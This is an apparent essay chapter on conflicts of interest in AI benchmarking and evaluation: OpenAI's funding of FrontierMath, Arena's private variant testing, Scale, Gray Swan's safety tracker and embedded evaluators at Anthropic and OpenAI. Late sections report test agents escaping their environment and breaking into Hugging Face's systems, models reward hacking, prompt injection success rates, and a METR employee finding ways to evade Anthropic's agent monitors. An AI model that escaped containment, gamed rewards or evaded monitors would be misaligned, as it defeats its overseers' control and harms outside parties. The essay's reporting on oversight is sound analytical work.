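A held-out set, made up of test problems that developers can't see, addresses part of this worry. If a model does much better on problems whose solutions its developer has than on similar ones whose solutions it lacks, the developer may have used the solutions. Epoch had no finished held-out set when OpenAI announced o3. Besiroglu's first statement implied that one existed, Glazer wrote that Epoch was still developing it, and Epoch said in a fuller account that it was finalising a set of 50 problems. In December, OpenAI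 had therefore tested o3 on problems it already had, and nobody had a held-out score to compare with the 25 percent.

The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, argued that even the planned set would be a sham, because OpenAI was going to receive the 50 problems without their solutions and could pay mathematicians to solve them. Romer also rejected Glazer's view of the incentives. He wrote that a company trying to dominate a market can profit from a lie that lasts only until its lead is unbeatable. In the incentive model described earlier, this would make R, the harm from losing a reputation, so small that lying is worthwhile even if exposure is certain.

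Romer was right that withholding only the solutions protects a benchmark less than withholding the problems too, but he was wrong to predict that OpenAI would never let Epoch assess o3 independently. His argument was about OpenAI's incentives, and he offered no evidence that it had cheated.

### Who ran the test

OpenAI ran the December test without Epoch, so it controlled both the elicitation and the choice of which runs to count. Either can raise a score even if no one has seen the answers.

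OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, and Epoch published its own results on 18 April, as Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s o3*. o3 scored about 10 percent in Epoch's test. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, a reprint of a TechCrunch article, OpenAI's December results had included a lower figure that matched Epoch's. The company had put a higher figure in the headline.

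Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its attempts) or allowed more computing per question. It also used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. OpenAI said it had also tuned the released version of o3 for speed, as Gülen (2025) noted in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap without a leak.

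Epoch's result also makes it unlikely that o3 had memorised all the solutions OpenAI has. By Epoch's later count, those cover 237 of the 290 problems, or 82 percent, so a model that had memorised them should have scored around 80 percent in Epoch's test, not 10. A few memorised answers, or some tuning towards the benchmark, would have been harder to detect. Epoch tested the version on sale, so it never confirmed the 25 percent score. Buyers who expected that score from the product were misled, whatever OpenAI did with the solutions.

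### Scores with and without OpenAI's access

Later tests allow a more direct comparison. In 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems that OpenAI also funded, to the original set, which Epoch calls Tiers 1–3. Epoch made two of the new problems public and withheld 20 of the other 48 from OpenAI completely, including the problem statements. This went further than the earlier held-out set and meets Romer's objection for those 20 problems.

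Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives separate scores for the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and those whose solutions it doesn't have. Epoch tested the model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, before its release.

| Private problems | Solved where OpenAI has the solution | Solved where it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

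A model that had learned the solutions should score higher in the middle column. GPT-5.4 Pro scored higher there in Tiers 1–3 but much lower in Tier 4, and Epoch found neither gap statistically significant. The Tiers 1–3 comparison is too imprecise to be very reassuring, because a standard calculation gives a 95 percent range from a 5-point disadvantage on the problems with known solutions to a 25-point advantage. The two groups of problems may also differ in difficulty.

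An earlier Tier 4 test also gave no sign that OpenAI's models depended on having the solutions, though the numbers are small. GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, including five of the 20 that OpenAI did not have, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. If access had made no difference and the problems had been equally hard, about three of the eight would have come from that group by chance.

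Even held-out problems pass through a developer's servers when Epoch tests a model through the developer's own service, and the company could try to collect them. Epoch ran one model by the Chinese developer DeepSeek on another company's servers "for data security". For OpenAI's models, the Tier 4 comparison assumes that OpenAI did not collect problems from earlier tests.

### What Epoch changed

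In January 2025 Epoch promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose sponsorship and access to the public without being asked. Epoch now states on its benchmark pages that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and "has exclusive access to a subset", and links to a conflict of interest statement. Its posts about individual results give the exact number of problems OpenAI can see, which readers need to judge a score. The overview page says only that OpenAI "supported" the project.

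Epoch has also disclosed payments from other developers. xAI paid Epoch to evaluate Grok 4 in July 2025 and provided computing credits. Epoch said it had signed no confidentiality agreement and would publish the results whatever they were. Grok 4 then scored 2 percent on Tier 4, although network failures and similar errors affected 8 of its 48 attempts. Publishing a paying client's poor score is modest evidence that the money did not determine what Epoch released.

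Even when its funding is disclosed, a benchmark can appear to favor its sponsor. In January 2026 Epoch repaired two faulty Tier 4 problems, one with an error in the grading program and one with an error in the wording. The only models it then listed as solving them were OpenAI's. Epoch said that for the grading error it regraded earlier answers, and for the wording error it reran every model that had scored above 10 percent on Tier 4. This was a reasonable way to treat all developers alike, and newer OpenAI models may have been better at these problems. But outsiders could not inspect the problems, so they had to trust Epoch on a correction that helped its sponsor.

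### The corrected version of June 2026

The benchmark had far more errors than the two repairs fixed. On 11 May 2026, Epoch disclosed on its overview page, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released a corrected version on 12 June, after a human review. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 123 problems corrected and 5 removed in Tiers 1–3, and 12 corrected and 7 removed in Tier 4. That is 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42 percent.

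Nothing suggests that OpenAI's money caused the errors. The restricted access may have helped them go unnoticed, since few people apart from Epoch, its contributors and OpenAI could compare a problem with its official answer. But any benchmark with secret problems has this weakness, whoever pays for it.

The correction also bears on the old suspicion that models had memorised answers. A model that had learned faulty official answers would have lost points when Epoch corrected them. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch's posts, reports that scores instead rose across the board and the rankings stayed broadly similar. That would be expected if models had often found the right answer but been marked wrong. A score for each corrected problem would be a better test, because a general rise could hide a few losses.

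The older o3 scores of 25 percent and 10 percent both come from versions of FrontierMath with many faulty problems, so neither can be compared directly with a score on the corrected version.

### The saturation of Tier 4

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and announced that the model "saturates" Tier 4 with a score of 98 percent. The results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 97.6 percent. OpenAI gives the score in the opening paragraph and in the table but does not mention in either place that it paid for the benchmark. A reader who has not followed Epoch's work would take the benchmark for an outside test with no ties to OpenAI.

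The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that by 12 September Astra had also solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI system had solved, and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated. A saturated benchmark can no longer distinguish between the best models, because they all score near the top.

The original conflict of interest could have inflated Astra's score, but probably not by much. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the corrected tier has 43 problems, two of them public. Astra's score of 97.6 percent corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems. Epoch had withheld 20 problems from OpenAI in the old version and removed only 7 from the whole tier. Unless Epoch has since shared some of the withheld problems, at least 13 that OpenAI has not seen should remain, and Astra missed at most one of them.

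Competitors' results support the same conclusion. In OpenAI's table, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 87.8 percent, or 36 of 41, although Anthropic has no access to the solutions. Leading models can evidently solve most of Tier 4 without the solutions. Astra leads both models by four problems, so OpenAI's access matters more for the claim that Astra is the best than for the claim that AI can now do mathematics at this level. The December 2024 score deserves much less confidence because OpenAI ran that test alone on problems it possessed, with no held-out set to check the score against.

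Epoch's newer mathematics benchmarks are less exposed to this conflict. Epoch alone owns FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of unsolved problems that it launched in July 2026. A program called a verifier checks whether a proposed solution works. Epoch sells access to the verifiers to anyone, and Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* discloses that OpenAI was the only buyer at launch. OpenAI therefore still pays Epoch, but it cannot buy an answer key because none exists. A buyer can use a verifier to check many attempts, but it still has to find the solution itself.

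*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses the same protection for 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Astra, which had solved nearly all of Tier 4, scored 3 percent.

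## Companies that rank models and sell services

OpenAI was the only developer that paid for FrontierMath, but several of the best-known rankings of AI models belong to companies that serve many developers. These companies publish their rankings for free and earn their income by selling private tests, data, advice or a product of their own. Developers have a reason to care about their place because readers and journalists follow the rankings.

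Design Arena is a site where visitors compare designs made by AI models. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimates that the site was earning $60 million a year by July 2026, one year after its launch. Its roughly 5.3 million users pay nothing. Most of the money comes from a few large customers, mainly leading AI developers, who buy private evaluations, data on users' preferences and benchmarking on the day a model launches.

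*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) gives an economic reason why a free ranking may be less accurate than its readers would like. A good benchmark benefits everyone who relies on its scores, but its maker can turn only a share of that benefit, α, into income. Suppose another round of checks would cost the maker $1 million and save its readers $5 million. If α is 0.1, the maker gains only $500,000 and skips the checks. Esposito and Zhang assume that α is below 1 and do not measure it. Their evidence that good evaluators are scarce comes from micro1, which supplies expert labour and benefits if buyers think experts are scarce, but the argument about income doesn't depend on that evidence.

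A company that sells services to the developers it ranks has further reasons to favor them. It could give customers more attempts than their rivals get, let them hide poor results, or delay rule changes they would dislike. But it also has a strong reason not to, since developers pay for a ranking only while readers believe it.

### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after that do not affect the ranking.

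Arena converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. If two models have ratings a and b, the first should beat the second with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400)).

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64 percent of the time, and a lead of 20 points about 53 percent. Arena calculates the ratings that best fit all the votes, and it doesn't need votes on every pair of models. If model A leads model B by 100 points and B leads model C by 100, the method predicts that A will beat C 76 percent of the time.

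A rating's margin of error shrinks as votes accumulate. If a model faces evenly matched opponents whose own ratings are accurate, its rating has a standard error of about 11 points after 1,000 votes and about 6 after 3,000. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model enters the ranking and says the number is typically higher.

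### Private tests before release

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million of these battles, involving 243 models from 42 providers. The first author and several co-authors worked at Cohere, a developer whose models Arena ranks. They disclosed this and said they began investigating after noticing that a Cohere model appeared in fewer battles than its commercial rivals.

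"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that developers could enter several versions of an unreleased model under codenames, see the results privately and release only one. The 27 Meta variants were all on the site in March 2025, and Meta had 16 more on a separate ranking for models that interpret images. Google had 10 on the main ranking between January and March, and university groups had none. Arena did not require developers to publish the scores of variants they did not release.

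Singh and colleagues also tried the method. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling Arena, and the copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

### What choosing the best of 27 does to a score

Suppose a developer enters 27 equally good variants, each with a true rating of 1,300, and the measured ratings have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. A single variant has about a 2.3 percent chance of scoring 1,320 or more. The chance that at least one of the 27 does so is 1 − 0.97725²⁷, or about 46 percent. On average, the highest of the 27 ratings is 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the developer can expect a top rating of about 1,320 for a model whose true rating is 1,300,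 even if every vote is honest.

By the same method, the better of two would score about 6 points too high, the best of ten about 15 and the best of fifty about 22.

Real variants differ in quality, so the winner's score reflects both quality and luck. The next table shows average results as the true differences among the 27 variants change, with the error held at 10 points.

| Standard deviation of true quality | Winner's measured lead over the average variant | Part that is real | Part that is luck |
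|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 10 points | 28 | 14 | 14 |
| 20 points | 45 | 36 | 9 |

As the variants become more different, luck contributes less to the winner's score, but the developer gains more from having tested so many.

Testing the winner again with new votes removes the part of its lead that came from luck, but not the real part. A rating based only on new votes is as likely to be too low as too high, because the errors in those votes didn't affect which model was selected. If Arena combines old and new votes, the excess shrinks more slowly. A rating with a 10-point error is based on roughly 1,200 votes, so adding 2,000 new ones would reduce a 20-point excess to about 7.5 points.

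### Arena's reply

Arena answered that the effect was small, about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it would disappear as new votes came in. The calculation above gives a similar result, with the winner of 50 equal variants scoring about 14 points too high after 3,000 votes each.

Singh and colleagues' estimate differs from Arena's mainly because they assumed a much wider spread of scores. Their simulation found that testing 10 variants could add about 100 points, which would require a standard deviation of about 65. Arena rightly objected that they had chosen the spread arbitrarily. Elsewhere in the paper, they report a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants. The two figures cannot both describe the same simulation, because testing more variants should produce a larger gain.

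Arena also dismissed the test with identical copies because the margins of error overlapped and the 17-point gap could be chance. It probably was chance, but that supports Singh and colleagues, because a developer who can keep the higher of two scores benefits from random variation.

The more important disagreement is about the part of the lead that is real. Arena argues that private testing helps developers find their best models, as a good benchmark should. The programmer Simon Willison replied that Arena had skipped the most interesting point. If companies can submit dozens of models and publish only the best score, he wrote, they have an incentive to game the ranking, and the public doesn't learn how good their other attempts were.

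Willison's objection matters if Arena's voters reward something other than quality. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the one people could download. Arena said Meta should have made clear that it had customised this version "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then published more than 2,000 of its battles and added the downloadable version. Surge AI later examined 500 votes from the ranking and disagreed with 52 percent of them, arguing that voters preferred confident, well-formatted answers to correct ones. Surge competes with Arena and relied on its own judgement of the answers, so the percentage is weak evidence. The Maverick case is stronger evidence because Arena itself confirmed that Meta had tuned a model to win votes. A chatbot that wins votes by sounding confident could serve a hospital worse than one with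 a lower rating.

Arena denied that it had favoured anyone. It said its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and any developer could submit models under them, within the limits of its capacity. It had also tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. This is a fairly good answer to the charge of secret privilege, but rules open to everyone still favour companies that can afford to build 27 variants.

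### Who got the data, and which models disappeared

A developer that runs its own model on Arena also receives the visitors' prompts from the model's battles and can learn from them. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of all the data, Google received 19.2 percent, and 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, together received 29.7 percent. The imbalance came partly from private variants and partly from how often Arena chose each model. On their busiest days, individual OpenAI and Google models appeared in up to 34 percent of battles, while no model from the small developer Reka exceeded 3.3 percent.

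Arena complained that the researchers had counted open models at only 8.8 percent of the ranking when the true figure was 40.9 percent. But the paper's figure, which it gives as 8.9 percent, covers only fully open-source models. The paper lists open-weight models separately, and the two categories together come to 38.6 percent, close to Arena's figure.

Singh and colleagues tested whether Arena data helps by training versions of a model on the same total amount of material but with different shares of Arena data. As the share rose from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but it improved little on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard differs from Arena because it has 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as the judge. The researchers cite a 98.6 percent correlation between the two, but that does not guarantee that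 human voters would reward this training as much as the automated judge did. The experiment shows that Arena data can teach a model to do well on Arena-like prompts, but not how much any company's rating rose as a result.

The study also found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models, while its code listed only 47 as retired. Of the models that disappeared without notice, 64 percent were open-weight or open-source. A retired model keeps a rating based on old prompts and opponents. If visitors' questions change, or if too few battles connect old models with new ones, the ratings stop being comparable. This would be a flaw even if Arena had no commercial interest in any model.

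### Arena's income and its present rules

The study's data on private variants ends in March 2025, before Arena incorporated in April and began selling evaluations in September. So payments for evaluations can't explain what Singh and colleagues found. But Arena did depend on developers for access to their models, and it wanted the newest ones on its site.

Investors put $100 million into LMArena in May 2025 and another $150 million in January 2026, according to CNA's *AI startup LMArena triples its valuation to $1.7 billion in latest fundraise*. When it announced the second round, LMArena (2026) said that its annualised revenue had passed $30 million and that it worked with OpenAI, Google and xAI, whose models it ranks. Annualised revenue reached $100 million in June, and the company raised a further $200 million in the autumn at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to UA.News' *Arena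 raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*.

The paid service gives developers detailed results on a schedule, with samples of the feedback behind them. When it launched the service, LMArena promised to evaluate all models by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest". But Sacra notes that its income depends on how actively developers test and release models. Singh and colleagues had proposed publishing every variant's score and capping the number of variants tested at once, for example at three, and either remedy could now reduce the company's sales.

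Arena has adopted neither. The current policy still lets developers test multiple variants of an unreleased model, and it still keeps the results private. Arena has made several other changes:

- It marks the score of any model that it tested anonymously as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. In its 2025 reply it had planned this only for developers that tested more than 10 models in parallel, and had set the threshold at 2,000 new votes. The present rule covers more models but gives no number.
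- If a developer wants a score on the day of an early release, it must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model. This closes the gap that Meta used.
- A public list shows which models Arena has retired, and a changelog has recorded changes in its scoring methods since July 2025.

The policy also guarantees that at least 20 percent of battles will involve only public models. Up to 80 percent can therefore include an unreleased model, so unpaid visitors may spend much of their time on developers' private tests.

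These rules remove most of the luck in the earlier calculation. But developers can still choose the variant that Arena's visitors like best, and outsiders can't see how many variants a developer tried.

Arena is also moving into safety with a new alignment ranking, which scores models on problems such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task. Cadena 3's *La plataforma de IA Arena alcanza una valoración de 3.1 mil millones* quotes the company as saying that the world needs a neutral third party to measure safety and that Arena is taking on this role. Models from OpenAI, an Arena customer, lead the preliminary ranking, but they may simply be the best behaved. If Arena published the number of private tests behind each entry, readers could rule out one source of inflated scores.

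### Partners and owners who are also in the ranking

Artificial Analysis, which publishes free rankings and sells benchmarking services, lets outside companies contribute to some of its tests. In September 2026 it launched a Cyber Index, which measures how well AI agents find and fix security holes in software (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The index combines three benchmarks, some contributed by partners. The launch partners were IBM, Nvidia, Vercel and Collinear AI. IBM and Nvidia also develop AI models.

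A partner that helps write a test knows what is in it and could prepare its own model accordingly, or could suggest tasks that suit its model. If the three benchmarks counted equally, a 15-point gain on one would raise the model's total by 5 points. Artificial Analysis names the partners at the top of its announcement, so readers at least know about the connection. It could also publish each partner's score with and without the partner's own tasks, much as Epoch splits its FrontierMath scores.

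Scale AI has a closer tie to a developer. It sells training data and testing to AI companies and also publishes rankings of their models, including Meta's. In June 2025 Meta bought 49 percent of Scale, without voting rights, for about $14 billion and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Scale described itself as independent after the sale, and without voting rights Meta can't simply give it orders. But Meta shares in Scale's profits, and Scale's staff know that Meta is their largest shareholder.

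A conflict of interest from ownership is harder to reduce than one from fees, because finding more customers would not shrink Meta's share of Scale. But if Scale published biased rankings, it would lose business with Meta's competitors, which would also reduce the value of Meta's investment. If Scale favoured Meta, Meta's models should consistently rank higher on Scale's tests than on similar tests by others. A gap on one test would be weak evidence of bias, since models have different strengths.

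### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro

Scale also built SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which a model must repair or extend real software. Automated tests of the changed code determine whether the model succeeded. In an audit published in July 2026, OpenAI judged about 30 percent of the tasks to be broken.

OpenAI had an interest in this result. The benchmark scores OpenAI's models, and a competitor partly owns the company that built it. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 tasks reject every correct answer. A model that solves 600 of the other 700 scores 60 percent, but it would score 86 percent if an audit removed the 300 faulty tasks. The audit would raise competitors' scores too, but not necessarily by the same amount, so a developer could benefit by being stricter about the tasks its own models fail.

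The finding could still be right. Developers run these benchmarks constantly and have engineers who can work out why a correct program fails a test. The 30 percent figure is also plausible, since Epoch found faults in a larger share of its own benchmark, FrontierMath.

Outsiders can check a claim that tasks are broken more easily than most claims in this field. If they can see the task, the proposed solution and the test that rejects it, they don't have to trust OpenAI. It is harder to check how OpenAI chose which tasks to examine. Reviewers could guard against bias by judging tasks without knowing which models had solved them, and by examining solutions that passed as carefully as those that failed, since a faulty test can also accept a wrong answer. If Scale conducted the review alone, it would also have a conflict of interest, because it would be judging its own product.

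### Security companies that rank safety

A company that sells protection for AI systems has a reason to show that those systems need it. Gray Swan, a startup that sells attack testing and protective software, launched a free ranking in late 2026 called the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers 17 measures of risk.

One measure is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model will read. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, an attack succeeded within 15 attempts 94.3 percent of the time against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 2.3 percent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Another measure is reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a high score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this least often, in 0.8 percent of cases, while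 Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did it in 62.8 percent.

Gray Swan says it pays for the public evaluations itself and controls the conclusions, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Gray Swan also developed 12 new safety tests with Nvidia. OpenAI, whose model came first on reward hacking, appointed Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, to its board in August 2024.

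These ties suggest three possible biases. First, Gray Swan might favour Nvidia because they work together. The results count against this, because Nvidia's model did worst on prompt injection and its open-weight models were among the worst on reward hacking.

Gray Swan might instead exaggerate the danger of open-weight models, because companies that run them on their own computers have to arrange their own protection and are natural customers. Nvidia's bad result fits this suspicion, but the reward hacking results don't, since two closed models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.7, did worse than the open ones. Gemini 4 Argon's low figure also makes it harder to argue that Gray Swan wanted every model to look unsafe, though a seller could still use one safe model to make the others look worse.

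The third possibility is a bias towards OpenAI. Google's models came first on prompt injection, so OpenAI did not lead in every category. OpenAI's models also top Arena's alignment ranking, which partly covers similar behaviour, but OpenAI is one of Arena's customers. Similar results from an evaluator with no connection to OpenAI would be more convincing.

A vendor can also make a risk look larger by its choice of measure, without favouring any model. If each attack on Nemotron had the same independent chance of success, a 94.3 percent chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would correspond to about 17 percent per attempt. Both numbers are accurate, and the larger one is relevant when an attacker can try repeatedly. But reporting the larger one also helps the vendor sell more protective software. The choice affects the percentages more than the order of the models.

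An evaluator with nothing to sell could test the suspicion of bias by repeating the same attacks on the open-weight models, which anyone can download. The suspicion would grow if Nemotron resisted most of them, or if other reasonable attacks reversed the ranking. Similar results would weaken it. Even a fair ranking would not show that Gray Swan's protective software works, so the evaluator could then repeat the attacks with the software switched on.

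## Evaluators hired or hosted by the developers they test

A company that publishes its own ranking decides what to measure and when to publish, but an evaluator that a developer hires, or invites in without pay, must agree on both with the developer before it sees anything the public can't. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let such evaluators work inside their companies. Within weeks, they were negotiating with the evaluators over who would control the reports.

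### From the contract to the report

Before an evaluator starts work, a contract with the developer sets the scope, the fee if there is one, and what the evaluator must keep secret. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story carried by The Indian Express, describes one contract Reuters saw that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Technology companies typically ask this of the firms they work with. It restricts an evaluator more than a supplier of office software, because the evaluator's job is to report on things outsiders can't see, and a broad definition of "confidential" can cover most of what it finds.

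In most outside evaluations so far, according to Charnock and colleagues, the evaluator has tested a version of the model that the developer provides through an external interface. Other evaluators review documents. Over the past year, METR has checked several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models. For a pilot review in 2025, METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on answers to more than two dozen questions and on a copy of a risk report that included five passages Anthropic had cut from the public version. METR tries to mark each conclusion that relies on nonpublic evidence, so readers know which ones they cannot check.

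Time is usually short. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that developers have demanded results so quickly that evaluators could not be confident in them.

The contract determines what a developer may do after reading an evaluator's draft report. A right to comment is the weakest, because the evaluator can ignore the comments. A right to redact lets the developer remove certain kinds of information but not change the conclusions. A right to approve lets it block the report. OpenAI told Reuters that it does not seek approval over the full text of reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions. Anthropic said that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work and establish a relationship with the company.

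SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is testing this arrangement. It has published a pilot review of one Anthropic risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the next report, dated August 2026. It needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

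A trial period is a sensible way to find out whether a new partner can keep secrets, but it also makes SecureBio's prospects depend on a company that will have just read its criticism. Anthropic could reduce this pressure by saying in advance that promotion depends only on the evaluator's competence and how well it protects information.

An approval right can distort the public record even if the developer seldom uses it. Suppose a developer commissions ten reviews, four of them critical, and approves all the favourable ones but only half the critical ones. The public sees eight reports, of which 25 percent are critical instead of 40 percent. Readers can correct for this if they know how many reviews the developer commissioned. In SecureBio's case, they know a review is under way and would notice if it never appeared. A critical report published under these terms is unusually believable because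 the developer could have blocked it.

### What an evaluator can see from inside

Leading developers now use their own models as agents, which carry out long tasks such as writing and running code with little supervision. How dangerous an agent is depends as much on the company's precautions as on the model. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to check whether a developer's monitoring covers the important activity, whether it reliably flags harmful behaviour, and whether anyone reviews the flags.

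In an invented example, a monitor covers 80 percent of agent sessions and flags 70 percent of the harmful ones it covers, and staff look at half of the flags in time to act. The company then stops 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 28 percent, of harmful sessions. A developer that reported only the 70 percent would be accurate but would leave out how many sessions the monitor covers and how often staff act in time. An outside tester with a public account could not estimate any of these numbers, even by trying hard to elicit bad behaviour from the model.

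In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking a subset of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a leading AI developer. METR (2026) reports that the employee found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. None of them severely undermined the main claims in the company's risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6.

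The vulnerabilities are good evidence for working inside Anthropic, since nobody could have found them through the public interface. The reassurance about the risk report is harder to assess. METR sent the full 26-page report to Anthropic and a redacted version to some METR staff. Most people at METR therefore could not check their colleague's work in full, and the public has to rely on METR's summary. Secrecy was reasonable because the pilot produced instructions for evading a monitor, but it left Anthropic as the only organisation with the complete findings about itself.

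### Six days at OpenAI

The second embedded assessment followed an accident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigate how the agents had behaved.

The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, because they noticed gaps in the data and asked for more. OpenAI provided a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, so under the original plan they would have written their report from the incomplete set. The gaps may have been an honest mistake in a hurried response, but an evaluator that cannot extend its stay has to rely on the evidence it is given first.

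Charnock and colleagues also report that the investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at data from the relevant infrastructure. The small team had far too much material to read, so it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from the finished report. After reading OpenAI's comments, METR and Redwood also revised the report's organisation, wording, emphasis and tone. According to The Indian Express, they said they had cut nothing else that mattered to their conclusions, and they did not retreat from any finding. They praised the access they had by the end. They also acknowledged worrying that developers might stop calling in evaluators after serious incidents, and said this worry had affected what they wrote, edited and redacted.

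This is the clearest admission so far that access can influence a report. The investigators felt this pressure without being threatened, and they worried about other evaluators' invitations as well as their own. In the incentive model described earlier, f would be the value of future access. The admission also makes the report more credible, because an evaluator that wanted to hide the pressure would not have mentioned it. Readers can trust the stated facts fairly well but may suspect that the pressure softened the tone.

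### The September pledges and the Accenture deal

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. As a first step he committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, who could publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised similar access at OpenAI, and the company said assessors should have "editorial independence". Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed the idea but warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight. Later that month President Trump and leading AI executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes independent evaluation but does not specify how it should work.

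Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead the work. Faculty will attack Anthropic's models to find flaws, test their safeguards and assess alignment, meaning whether the models behave as their developers intend. Its staff are to have access comparable to an employee's, which would let them observe models during training and follow decisions about releasing them.

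Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year. By comparison, METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. The two companies' combined investment of at least $2 billion is for building capacity in the field, so it isn't Accenture's fee. But Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly, so this is a client-pays arrangement.

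### The Accenture deal and the evaluators' three conditions

On the day Anthropic announced the deal, the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, published an open letter about embedded evaluation. More than 100 researchers had signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, and by mid-October there were more than 200 signatures. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes its minimum conditions for an organisation to count as meaningfully independent:

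- Leading AI companies do not own or govern it.
- It has no other significant commercial business with them.
- It accepts no payment or other reward that depends on what it finds.

The signatories also asked for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

Accenture appears to meet the condition on ownership. It is a large, separate consulting company, and nothing reported about the deal gives Anthropic a share of it or a say in how it operates. The condition does not cover evaluators that own part of a developer, but Anthropic's own standard, set out in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), rules out evaluators that hold equity in the company they evaluate.

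Accenture does not meet the condition on other business. In December, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on its model Claude. In March 2026, Accenture launched a security product that runs on Claude, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety*. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Earlier in 2026, Accenture projected that its work with key AI partners, including Anthropic and OpenAI, would more than double over the coming year.

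A damaging report on Claude could therefore cost Accenture far more than an evaluation contract, because Accenture's clients would learn that the system its consultants are installing for them has a serious flaw. Arthur Andersen was in a similar position because of its consulting work for Enron.

DeAngelo's argument about large audit firms offers a partial defence, because Accenture has many other clients to lose. But those clients will punish Accenture only if they learn that a safety report was too lenient and care about it. A company that hires Accenture to modernise its payroll may never hear about the report, and outsiders can hardly check findings about Anthropic's internal systems. The chance of exposure, q in the incentive model, may be too low for Accenture's size to matter.

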